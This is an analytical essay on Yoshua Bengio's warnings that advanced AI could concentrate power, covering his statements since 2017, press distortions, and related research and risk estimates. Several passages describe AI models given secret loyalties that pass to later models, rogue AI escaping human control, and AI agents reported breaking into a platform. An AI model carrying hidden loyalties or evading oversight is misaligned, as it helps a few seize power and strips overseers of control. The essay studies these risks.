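# Yoshua Bengio's warnings that advanced AI could concentrate power

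## What has Bengio said about AI and concentrated power, and where?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, roughly computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies almost all current AI. He is the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Since 2023 he has spent much of his time warning about the technology he helped create. Among other things, he warns of what he calls concentration of power, in which a few people, companies or governments could use advanced AI to gain so much control over everyone else that elections, courts, markets and rival states could no longer counter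 it.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to people who work at the firms building the most capable general-purpose systems ("frontier AI"), Bengio wrote that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings about AI because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT led him to take the dangers seriously. In March 2023 he co-signed a call for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems, and two months later he endorsed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun publicly disagreed, as Bengio recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence by a large group of experts, and co-chairs the United Nations scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa. In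 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design.

Bengio uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean AI that surpasses them. He defines both by what a system can do. In a 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he called the question of whether machines have "true" intelligence a distraction from risk. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Loss of control means an AI system pursues goals that no human can correct or stop.

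Much of what Bengio says in public concerns loss of control. His warning about concentrated power is separate, because it applies even when an AI does exactly what its owner tells it to do.

### From market dominance to superhuman AI

In 2017, at an AI conference in Toronto, Bengio told Axios that concentrated wealth leads to concentrated power and that monopoly is therefore "dangerous for democracy" (*Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech*). Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had by then built a large lead in AI research. Bengio thought the lead would grow, because having more data and customers gives a company an advantage that rivals find hard to overcome, and because the best scientists want to work at the best laboratories. He said AI therefore "naturally lends itself to a winner take all" situation.

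The Axios headline is a little stronger than the interview. Axios reported that Bengio wanted governments to break the companies up, but when the reporter asked him about this directly, he harrumphed and answered that governments should enforce antitrust law, adding that they had become "so meek in front of companies". The interview does not discuss machines smarter than people. Bengio did speak of "the country and company" that dominates the technology, so he was already thinking about states as well as firms, as he does in his later statements.

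Between 2017 and 2023, Bengio came to think that superhuman AI was closer. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted on his blog on 24 June 2023, he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. The FAQ is a dialogue with a sceptic who thinks nobody should worry, and it discusses power in two places. The preamble lists concentration of power, along with discrimination, among the social harms that AI was already causing. Bengio wrote that expertise, power and capital were collecting "in the hands of a small non-representative group of humans", mostly white men with computer science degrees from the richest countries. Later, in an answer about who should have access to superhuman AI, he imagined an improvement in the algorithms that suddenly made a system much more intelligent. The people running it, he wrote,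 would have "something like dynamite in their hands", a comparison that suggests an accident as much as a coup. He asked for handlers with high ethical standards and strict procedures, with a committee making the important decisions.

Bengio discussed the deliberate use of AI to rule over others much more plainly in an essay he wrote that September for the *Journal of Democracy*. He argued that, without regulation, AI would concentrate wealth and power in a few individuals, companies and countries. In the extreme case, the few people who controlled superhuman AIs would hold "a level of power never before seen in human history", which he thought flatly contradicted the principle of democracy. He described how governments could use AI to entrench themselves through surveillance, monitoring of online discussion, automated policing and weapons. He also warned that humanity as a whole could be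 in danger if one democratic country controlled the most advanced systems and political upheaval then crippled its democracy.

On 6 December 2023, Bengio warned about concentrated power at a US Senate forum on AI risk. His *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described two challenges. The first was technical, since nobody knows how to build advanced AI that reliably follows its developers' intentions. The second was social and political. Even if people knew how to control AI, it would remain dangerous in the hands of those who wanted to use it "to obtain economic, political or military dominance". He added that a single organisation could wield great power with a very capable AI if it kept control of the system. This danger therefore depends on people being able to control AI, which would resolve most of the other dangers he warns about.

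Bengio had already named all three kinds of dominance in his September essay, as temptations for governments. He specified that economic dominance would be over other countries and political dominance over opponents at home. In the December Senate statement, he applied all three to anyone who might hold the technology.

In the 2024 blog post, Bengio added that society has to ensure that "no single human, no single corporation and no single government" can turn AGI against the common good. He warned that corporations could use AGI to co-opt their governments, governments could use it to oppress their people, and nations could use it to dominate other nations. The first warning partly returns to his 2017 complaint that governments were too timid with companies, but the companies would now have a far stronger tool. He treated all of this as a "coordination problem" alongside the alignment problem,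 and said explicitly that a method for controlling an ASI would not solve it.

In September 2024, CNBC interviewed Bengio at the One Young World Summit in Montreal. NBC Philadelphia carried the interview in *AI systems could 'turn against humans'*. "Intelligence gives power," Bengio said. "So who's going to control that power?" He expected very few organisations and countries to have advanced AI systems because they cost billions of dollars to build and train, and he thought this was already the case. He said concentrated economic power could be bad for markets, political power for democracy, and military power for geopolitical stability. He thought such outcomes were possible within decades, and said that if they came in five years, "we're not ready".

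A month later, Bengio addressed readers concerned with security policy in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024), a paper published by the Aspen Institute. He asked much the same question: "Who will control this great power and to what ends?" He again paired it with the question of whether people could control machines smarter than themselves at all.

By the end of 2025, Bengio was listing concentrated power among the catastrophic risks of AI. On 11 December he published an essay in the *Digitalist Papers*, a series that, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), brings together experts in economics, law, technology and political science with leaders from industry and civil society. In his summary of the essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he named three new categories of catastrophic risk: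 destructive chaos caused by weak actors, loss of human control to rogue AIs, and "concentration of power among strong actors". In the preamble to his 2023 FAQ, he had grouped concentrated power with ongoing social harms, which he acknowledged before discussing catastrophic risks.

### A few chief executives, or two governments

In early 2026, as the second International AI Safety Report came out, Bengio told Transformer that the media and people in general pay too little attention to "these kinds of power issues". The interview, *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, is mostly about deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he gave two examples of domestic power issues that don't require superintelligence. Companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies and oligopolies, and politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power against their opponents.

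In a fireside chat at the 2026 Copenhagen Summit, which Common Sense Media recorded, Bengio said that more intelligent systems are more powerful, and that "a few CEOs" and "two governments" are both bad answers to the question of who controls that power. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI power* transcribes the passage. He went on to say that, at the current rate, economies will in a few years depend on AI as completely as they now depend on oil, and that if two countries control AI, "they will basically call the shots".

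Bengio used nearly the same words in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI geopolitics*. He told Thompson that on the present path there will be "two countries calling the shots", and asked what would then happen to the others. He did not name the two countries in that passage, but he presumably meant the United States and China, since he and Thompson had just been discussing the race between them.

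The oil comparison introduces a danger mostly missing from Bengio's earlier statements. A country that depends on foreign AI can lose its say because the supplier can set terms, even if no one attacks it or wishes it harm. In 2017, he warned that a company that had become too big could harm competitors and citizens. In 2023 and 2024, he warned that someone could deliberately use a superhuman system to dominate. One might expect the worry about dependence from a Canadian speaking to Danes. It also assumes much less advanced technology than the 2023 warning did, since an economy can come to depend on a system well short of superintelligence.

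The two-country version of Bengio's warning has not replaced the others. On 15 June 2026 the Italian broadcaster Rai published an interview in which he ranked his fears. According to the English transcript, CEOInterviews' *AI: Evolution Out of Control?* (2026), he put loss of control first. His second fear, chiefly about governments and their own societies, was another great danger that he called "perhaps less extreme, but much more likely". He said governments will use AI to dominate society, hollow out democracy or upset the balance between states. He asked viewers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with today's AI, and then with the AI of two or three years' time, designing new weapons and monitoring every citizen. The transcript appears to be a translation, so the exact wording may be unreliable, but the ranking is clear enough.

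In the Rai interview, Bengio said that concentrated power was considerably more probable than people losing control of AI, the danger he is best known for warning about. He gave no numbers. He had told the Senate in 2023 that controllable AI would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. In the interview he went further, saying that a highly controllable AI would make it easier for those in power to control people. If so, progress on keeping AI under control could make the danger of concentrated power worse.

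The press covered little of this that autumn. In September 2026 the news agency AFP interviewed Bengio about AI agents built by OpenAI that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The resulting story, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), is almost entirely about autonomous systems escaping human control. It comes closest to discussing concentrated power in its last sentence, where Bengio hopes for a world closer to democratic values and "values of power sharing". The emphasis is understandable given the news that month, but it fits his complaint to Transformer.

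Over nine years, Bengio has named more and more candidates who could come to dominate through AI, but his objection has stayed much the same. He argues that nobody should hold that much power, and he nearly always says that democracy is at stake. He rarely argues that a particular company or government is wicked. He also repeats his wording, with "Intelligence gives power" appearing in both the CNBC interview and the conversation with Thompson, and in slightly different English in the Rai transcript.

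### How the CNBC interview changed in the retelling

The CNBC interview is also the statement that other outlets have most visibly altered. Near the end of his remarks on power, Bengio mentioned "people who might want to abuse that power" and "people who might be happy to see humanity replaced by machines". He immediately added, "it's a fringe, but these people can have a lot of power", and said that they could act unless society put guardrails in place right away. The word "fringe" could refer to both groups, but it fits the second much better, since wanting to abuse power is not unusual.

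In his other writings, Bengio treats people who seek dominance separately from people who want AI to succeed humanity. In the Senate statement, he discussed the first group as part of the social and political challenge. In a passage of the same statement on loss of control, he wrote that AI researchers who have publicly said they would like super-capable AIs to succeed humanity might deliberately tell a powerful AI to put its own preservation first. He thought that acting on such a goal should be a crime. In the 2024 blog post, he raised the same concern about a small minority who "would welcome AI overlords".

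The two groups want nearly opposite things from AI. People who hope to dominate a market or a country need an AI that obeys them and other people to dominate, while those who would welcome a machine takeover are content for human control to end, including their own.

The change of emphasis began with CNBC. Its article opens with Bengio's general concerns. Before quoting him on power, CNBC says that certain people who hold "a lot of power" may even want machines to take humanity's place. That summary includes the second group but omits the first. It also changes "might be happy to see" to "may even want", a small step from tolerating an outcome to seeking it.

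Futurism took this further, opening with the claim that members of "an elite tech 'fringe'" want AI to replace humans. Bengio used the word "fringe" but not "elite tech", and Futurism dropped his "might". However, it kept the fringe separate from the people who might abuse power, and lower down it quoted his sentence about the two groups in full, along with his remarks on economic, political and military power.

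Business Today merged two groups that Bengio had distinguished. Its article of 2 December 2024, *'Want humans to be replaced'*, quotes him directly as saying that people "might want to abuse that power and replace humanity with machines". The quotation omits his second "there are people", so it attributes both aims to the same people. The headline also puts words in quotation marks that Bengio did not use, and the article rewrites his "if it's five years, we're not ready" as a sentence about being five years away from human-level AI.

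Business Today may well have worked from Futurism and not from the interview. Both describe the fringe or its methods as "elite", and both say that trouble will follow if human-level AI arrives before policy is ready, which CNBC's article does not say. Business Today also reports that Bengio warned of "economic, political, and military dominance". In the interview he spoke of concentrations of economic, political and military power, and "dominance" is closer to what he had told the Senate a year earlier. The word therefore reflects his views, though not what he said in the interview. The merged quotation misrepresents both, because it excludes the case he had described to the senators, in which a person keeps the AI under control and uses it to rule.

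## How does he think control of AI could become dominance over others?

Bengio has never set this argument out in one place from start to finish. He comes closest in the paper he wrote for the Aspen Institute in October 2024, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. There he sorts the dangers into four kinds: adversaries who use AI to attack a country, threats to democratic processes, threats to the rule of law, and loss of control to rogue AIs. The step from controlling an AI to controlling other people comes under the rule of law, in one dense paragraph. Other parts of the paper and some of his other writings supply the rest. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

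1. Only a few organisations can afford to build frontier AI.
2. The owner of an AI as good as the best AI researchers can run it as hundreds of thousands of copies, whose work will widen the owner's lead.
3. Whoever sets the goals of an ASI gains better scientific, psychological and planning abilities than other human organisations have.
4. The first to hold an ASI can use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop rivals from getting one.
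5. Democracy rests on the fact that one person cannot easily defeat a majority who can communicate and coordinate, and an ASI could change that.

If all five hold, whoever controls the first ASI could dominate everyone else. Bengio writes "may" and "could" almost throughout, and he says nobody can guarantee that such scenarios will happen.

### How a lead could become decisive

In his 2024 blog post, Bengio reasoned that the computing cost of training the most advanced systems is growing exponentially, so very few organisations will be able to train them, which gives those few "immense power". He also pointed out that running or adapting a finished model costs much less and does not require the latest chips. These organisations can therefore keep their monopoly only if they keep their models' trained parameters secret. Bengio thought the leading laboratories had a weak security culture, and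 a thief who copied the parameters could break the monopoly.

A modest lead could grow because AI systems can be copied. Developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a top system, but can then run many copies of it in parallel. If the system matched the best handful of researchers at a laboratory, the Aspen paper says, its owner would have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of them, all available to design better AI. Some experts whom Bengio cites think the step from AGI to ASI could then take between a few months and a few years. For this to happen, the system would need to match people only at AI research.

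Bengio does not explain why this would widen the leader's advantage when its rivals would presumably get automated researchers too. The gap in capability could widen even if a rival stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose a company follows the leader's path six months later, and capability on some scale doubles every year. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the leader is 64 times as capable after six months at that pace. This assumes that the leader keeps its discoveries to itself and that progress is limited by a shortage of researchers. If the limit is chips or the time it takes to run experiments, several hundred thousand extra researchers might spend much of their time waiting.

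Bengio sees AI as the ability to answer questions correctly and achieve goals, so whoever chooses the questions and goals gets the benefit. His evidence that AI could give its owner psychological influence is a study that compared GPT-4 with people at changing someone's opinion in a text conversation. By Bengio's account, GPT-4 was substantially more persuasive than humans when it could see the person's Facebook page. He thought a little specialised training would improve it further, and that someone could probably do this with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That last point counts against concentration, because if anyone can download a skilled persuader, persuasion alone will not set the owner of an artificial superintelligence apart. The owner's advantage would have to come from better planning or from much greater persuasiveness.

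Bengio's argument that a large advantage could become dominance depends on the first holder being able to block everyone else. He says extreme concentration of power could follow if no "counter-acting power" prevents an ASI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to defeat or dominate everyone else. He also suggests that people could use an ASI this way without malicious intent. They may persuade themselves that they have to because a political opponent, a business competitor or a foreign enemy will otherwise do it first.

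In Bengio's account, modern democracy emerged from communication technologies, from postal systems and newspapers to fax machines, which let large numbers of people act together. This is thin as history, since twentieth-century dictators had newspapers and telephones too. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that large numbers of people can check a ruler because the ruler depends on other people.

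### What people in power would no longer need from others

Bengio's blog post warns of companies co-opting governments, governments oppressing their people and states dominating other states, but says less about why the people who can now prevent this would lose the power to do so. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains much of this. Modern states need many soldiers to follow orders, but they would need fewer if they had armies of drones or, more speculatively, robots. In the economy, workers now receive about 55% of GDP. As AI automates their jobs, that share will start to fall and more economic power will pass to the owners of capital, who are far fewer. This holds whether the profits go to AI laboratories, chip makers or other businesses.

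A company now needs employees, who can quit, strike or talk to the press, and lawyers and lobbyists to deal with the state. AI could replace most of these people. In an interview from autumn 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio said that economic power "can easily turn into political power", because a rich company can buy influence and might use AI to sway elections. Governments are badly placed to resist, since they neither own the technology nor employ people who understand it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a similar outcome, unlikely but extreme, in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, assumes only human-level AI, so this route may not need superintelligence.

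AI does not give a company an army, at least at first. As Rob Wiblin remarked to Bengio in May 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, companies "don't have their own military yet". A government can still send the police to a data centre, so the company has to win the government over, or make it dependent, before officials decide to use force.

A government that wants to oppress its people needs police, soldiers, censors and informers, any of whom may refuse. According to Bengio's blog post, autocratic governments already use AI to spread propaganda and to control dissent through face recognition and internet surveillance. He told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide dictatorship built on AI would be much harder to remove than fascism or the Soviet regime, which had no comparable tools for watching people and shaping their opinions. Its rulers could also use AI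 to find and kill their opponents.

The Aspen paper briefly mentions one such route, the self-coup, in which a leader who holds office lawfully takes powers the law doesn't grant. Bengio doesn't describe how it would work, but AI's role is fairly clear. A leader who tries this today has to ask officials to carry out unlawful orders and hope that the army goes along. If obedient machines did enough of that work, the leader would need fewer people to cooperate. This is probably the most believable route, because the leader already has legal authority and control of the armed forces, and would not need an ASI or a lead over other countries.

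A state that wants to dominate other states needs soldiers, weapons scientists and usually allies, and it has to bargain with governments it cannot defeat. AI could replace the soldiers and much of the scientific work. Bengio also fears that it could remove the need to bargain. In the blog post he wrote that deals between people or countries only work when neither side can be sure enough of defeating the other. He was explaining why a superhuman AI might not keep a bargain with humanity, but the reasoning applies equally to a state that owns such an AI. He mentioned first-strike weapons, including cyberweapons, and the possibility of "an autocratic world government". In the Obsolete interview he said the end point of all these concentrations of power is an authoritarian world government that uses AI to watch everyone.

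Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to this route. A country with nuclear-armed submarines could retaliate even after losing its computer networks and air force, so an attacker would need a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Bengio does not say how an ASI would provide either. International dominance therefore depends more than the two domestic routes do on the claim that the first holder of ASI can block its rivals.

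### Why alignment does not solve the problem

In his 2023 essay, Bengio used "misalignment" for any gap between what one party wants and what another party does on its behalf, whether or not an AI is involved. A malicious operator is misaligned with society. A discriminatory system may be misaligned with an operator who never wanted it to discriminate. A rogue AI is misaligned with both its operator and society. Perfect alignment with the operator would correct such a discriminatory system and prevent most rogue AIs, but it would leave a malicious operator's intentions unchanged and provide a more dependable tool for carrying them out.

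People could also misuse the AI that Bengio himself is working on. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, which learns to estimate how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before another AI acts and rejects any action above a set threshold. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his mathematics makes it extremely unlikely that such a system would do something bad of its own accord, but that it offers no guarantee against "bad people" using the system. He described the threshold as something society decides, but a dictator who owned the system could set it himself or remove the guardrail. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that LawZero appointed its board partly to keep the work from becoming "a tool of domination".

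His progress on Scientist AI is also one reason he now worries more about dictatorship. He told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide dictatorship is "probably even more likely" than loss of control, explaining that he now sees a way to avoid losing control unintentionally. Someone who expects Scientist AI to fail therefore has less reason to rank the two risks this way.

In the blog post, Bengio suggests that the political problem matters more than alignment. Solving alignment would still leave the political problem, but if people solved the political problem perfectly, he wrote, solving alignment would not be strictly necessary, since everyone could agree not to run experiments that might produce an uncontrolled AGI.

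Technical work may still be of some use. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (separate from the LessWrong article) suggests alignment audits and better internal security to stop people from secretly training an AI to serve their own interests. Such an audit would check whose interests the AI serves. That could work well against a rogue executive, but much less well against a government that chooses the auditors.

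### Dictators, democracies and Bayes's theorem

Bengio also thinks that concentrated power makes loss of control more likely. In the 2023 essay, he argues that authoritarian rulers make bad decisions because nobody can check them, and that they care more about keeping power than about risks to their population or to humanity. Both tendencies make unsafe decisions about powerful AI more likely.

He explains the bad decisions with an analogy from machine learning. A system trained by maximum likelihood looks for the single explanation, θ, that makes the observed data, D, most probable. It then predicts as though that explanation were certainly true:

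θ* = the θ that maximises P(D | θ), and the prediction is P(y | θ*)

A Bayesian system keeps all the explanations, weights each one by how probable it is given the data, and averages their predictions:

P(y | D) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(θ | D)

Bengio compares dictators to AI systems that act on one interpretation with unwarranted confidence, and democracies to systems that weigh and combine many interpretations.

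Suppose a ruler must decide whether to switch on a new AI system and starts with two equally plausible theories about it. Under the first, the system is harmless, and under the second, it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The evidence so far makes the harmless theory 60% likely and the dangerous one 40%. A ruler who reasons by maximum likelihood adopts the harmless theory and sees no risk. A Bayesian multiplies 40% by 50% and sees a 20% chance of disaster. With enough data the two methods usually give similar answers, so the difference matters most when evidence is scarce, as it would be for the first superhuman AI.

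The analogy explains overconfidence well, but it is much weaker as an account of democracy. Elections usually pick one winner, who governs on one programme, which looks more like maximum likelihood than averaging. The number of people who vote for a view may also have little to do with the evidence for it. And if voters have all heard the same persuasive AI, combining their opinions may count one opinion millions of times. Parliaments, courts and opposition parties fit the Bayesian picture better, because they keep the losing view under consideration after the vote.

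Bengio's own research creates a further problem for the analogy. Scientist AI is meant to approximate a Bayesian predictor, and he says it will hedge when it is unsure. A dictator who owned one could get the 20% estimate that a confident ruler would miss. The dictator might ignore it, but if the machine can supply the careful reasoning, the argument depends more on Bengio's second reason, that such rulers put their own power first. The Aspen paper makes a simpler argument that doesn't need statistics, which is that totalitarian regimes lack "good self-correcting mechanisms" and might unintentionally let a rogue ASI emerge. A government that can admit a mistake and reverse it has an advantage even if its initial reasoning is no better.

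Racing is the other link between the two dangers. Bengio warned in the Aspen paper that hurrying to reach AGI before adversaries could "greatly increase" the threats to democracy as well as the threat from rogue AIs. In the blog post he worried that governments would take an adversary's supremacy more seriously than loss of control, because centuries of war have made supremacy familiar while loss of control still sounds speculative. He is probably right about how governments would react, but democracies and private companies race as well as dictators. Racing makes accidents more likely on the way to dominance, but a ruler who had already defeated every rival would have nobody left to race against, and the greater danger then would be bad judgement.

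### Would anything stop it?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis published in October, that concentrated power can be dangerous without leading to catastrophe. They accept that AI can shift power among people while working exactly as its operators intend, but they argue that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow. Showing that also requires explaining how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not support the whole chain.

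This objection is a bigger problem for Bengio's warning about a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can remove, because he has to show that each check would fail and keep failing. He can argue that an ASI in a few hands would threaten democracy without showing that the damage would be permanent.

Bengio's argument is strongest on how AI could overcome popular resistance. Surveillance makes resistance harder to organise, persuasion makes people less willing to try, and automated force means fewer soldiers have to agree to suppress it. The premise about democracy therefore matters to his argument, although the point about soldiers comes mainly from the LessWrong article. Bengio says very little about refusal by insiders such as engineers and civil servants, whose cooperation a ruler would need until the machines could run themselves.

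Bengio mostly asserts, rather than shows, that whoever leads in AI could hold off rivals. The Aspen paper lists cyberattacks, political influence and military force as ways to block them, but it does not show that any of these would work against a prepared opponent. 80,000 Hours observes that almost everyone has an interest in preventing AI from concentrating power, including most of today's powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to their rivals. Bengio might reply that shared interests are not enough, since he compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is rational for itself and all end up worse off. That comparison explains why companies fail to slow down together, but not why the companies and countries that are behind would fail to join forces against the leader, which they could do while still racing.

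He wrote in the blog post that laws and treaties take years, if not decades, to put in place, while automated researchers might turn AGI into ASI within months. If he is right, most remedies from courts, legislatures and treaties would come too late, and so would a coalition of rivals. His argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about copies, for which he has a plausible mechanism but no demonstration. The Aspen paper also says that malicious use of AI could "gradually" enable extreme concentrations of power. A gradual process is easier to believe, but it would leave opponents more time to respond.

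It is harder to show that such dominance would be permanent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an AI dictatorship would be "much harder" to get rid of than earlier ones, not that removing it would be impossible. His reasons concern the public and foreign enemies, but dictators have often been overthrown by their own associates, and he does not explain why the small group controlling a superintelligent AI would stay united.

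## Have other researchers and the state of the AI industry borne him out?

Other researchers have developed parts of the argument that Bengio treated only briefly, including why a dictator's associates might not bring the dictator down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems of very fast AI progress, points out that obedient machines could replace even the supporters a dictator now relies on, who can desert. The regime could also store a copy of a model it knew to be loyal and keep replacing its machines with fresh copies, so their loyalty would never fade. This works better for one ruler than for a group, whose members would still have to worry about one another.

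The paper refers readers to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*, which describes three ways to get control of enough military AI for a coup. A government might train military systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. Insiders at an AI company might give its models secret loyalties to one person, which the models would pass on to later models while seeming to work normally. A company or country far ahead in hacking might take over many military systems at once.

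A coup of this kind might not need much force. Hadshar's profile notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed if they stop everyone else from coordinating against them, and AI might help them do that. But mature democracies almost never have coups, as Hadshar concedes. The hidden objectives that researchers had trained into models were also still basic and easy to detect when Hadshar wrote the profile.

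Neither the profile nor the 2025 paper cites Bengio, though the paper cites the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that he endorsed in 2023. The authors may well have read him, since his essay on AI and democracy came out two years earlier, but they reach the worry differently. Bengio mostly starts from how much an ASI could do, while they start from the people a ruler would no longer need. The profile and the paper are less independent of each other than they are of Bengio. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, and Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*. It is probably fairer to count this work as one line of research that agrees with Bengio than as several separate confirmations.

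*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also contains a toy model of how a small economic lead could grow. Suppose two economies follow the same path, where t is time and n sets how sharply growth speeds up:

E(t) = e^(t^n)

If economy A is c units of time ahead of economy B, the ratio between them is:

A/B = e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

With n = 1 (ordinary exponential growth), a lead of one unit of time makes A about 2.7 times as large as B, and the ratio stays constant. With n = 2, A is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though B is still only one unit of time behind. This is the economic version of Bengio's premise that automated researchers would widen a lead. It has a similar weakness, because it ignores the possibility that B could copy A and skip ahead.

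### How likely is it that a few people take control?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment in time. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. The estimate excludes cases where power drifts to a few people without anyone deliberately seizing it.

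Torges considered the leader of the most advanced autocracy, the leader of the most advanced democracy, the heads of frontier AI companies, and coalitions among them. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI (a probability of 2% to 10%). The autocracy would have to catch up first, perhaps by stealing models, sabotaging rivals or outspending them. It would have a better chance if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, because industrial capacity would then matter more. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

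Companies rank lower because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) is less sure that this check would hold. If AI-run attacks become too fast for people to stop, police and armies will need AI to defend against them, and if one company is far enough ahead, only its AI will be good enough. The people meant to restrain the company would then depend on it. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

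Both of Cotra's scenarios need very rapid progress, and a government might well step in before either was complete. *Extreme power concentration* predicts that governments will seek more control over AI as it becomes more transformative, perhaps by merging development into a single project. That would weaken the companies and strengthen heads of government, which fits Torges's ranking of the two.

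The 23% is mostly personal judgement, as Torges acknowledges. For each route, the post combines a gut estimate with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Each result is a range, and the total is the sum of the midpoints. Adding them is reasonable as long as the routes do not overlap, since only one group can end up in control of the future. The ranges are wide enough that the total could be a few points lower, and counting less likely routes might raise it to about 25%.

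Torges gives a 70% chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage, but doesn't argue for the figure in the post. The figure affects almost every route, and if it works as a simple multiplier, halving it to 35% would lower the total to about 12%. Bengio mostly asserts that the first holder of an ASI could hold off its rivals, and Torges's estimate has the same weakness.

The 23% estimate assumes that alignment is solved. *Extreme power concentration* points out that people who want power may hesitate to use AI to seize it if they suspect the AI might turn on them. Solving alignment removes that deterrent, so the estimate describes the worlds in which a power grab would be most tempting. The estimate also can't support Bengio's view that a worldwide dictatorship is more likely than loss of control, because it excludes most loss of control by assumption. Someone who thinks there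 is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 12% from these scenarios, and would still need a separate figure for loss of control to compare it with.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

A much larger group has judged the danger over a shorter period. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

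Power centralisation came fourth for severity, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the order of the four means little. The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 11% if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to choose their top three concerns from the list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. AI risk specialists are therefore paying attention to these power issues, though Bengio may be right that the media neglect them.

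The 18% estimate covers more than dictatorship. The study defines the risk as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unequal benefits and greater inequality, which includes much ordinary market dominance. A global collapse of democracy would count as catastrophic, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The experts also disagreed more about this risk than about risks with clearer precedents, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues warn that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

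The results allow a rough check on Bengio's ranking of the two dangers. The experts gave AI misalignment, the category nearest to loss of control, about a 17% chance of catastrophe without new mitigations and 9% with them. They rated power centralisation slightly higher in both cases, but the difference is far too small to support his claim in the Rai interview that it is "much more likely".

Saeri and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, as a catalogue of threats ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. They took their definition of power centralisation from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts the risks in 74 existing frameworks, so the experts were not rating Bengio's version of the danger. The safety report is a collective review, and chairing it does not make Bengio's own forecasts its findings. His ranking of dictatorship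 above loss of control comes from his interviews.

### How few organisations can build frontier AI?

Bengio's first premise, that only a few organisations can afford to build frontier AI, is easier to test because it is partly about the present. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a few companies already dominate AI development because it costs so much, and training Grok 4, the most expensive model at the time, cost an estimated $480 million.

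Computing capacity is also unevenly spread between countries, and the United States has much more of it than China. Torges judges that autocracies lag in most aspects of AI, though how far depends on the measure. On computing capacity alone, Bengio's picture of two countries in control may overstate China's position.

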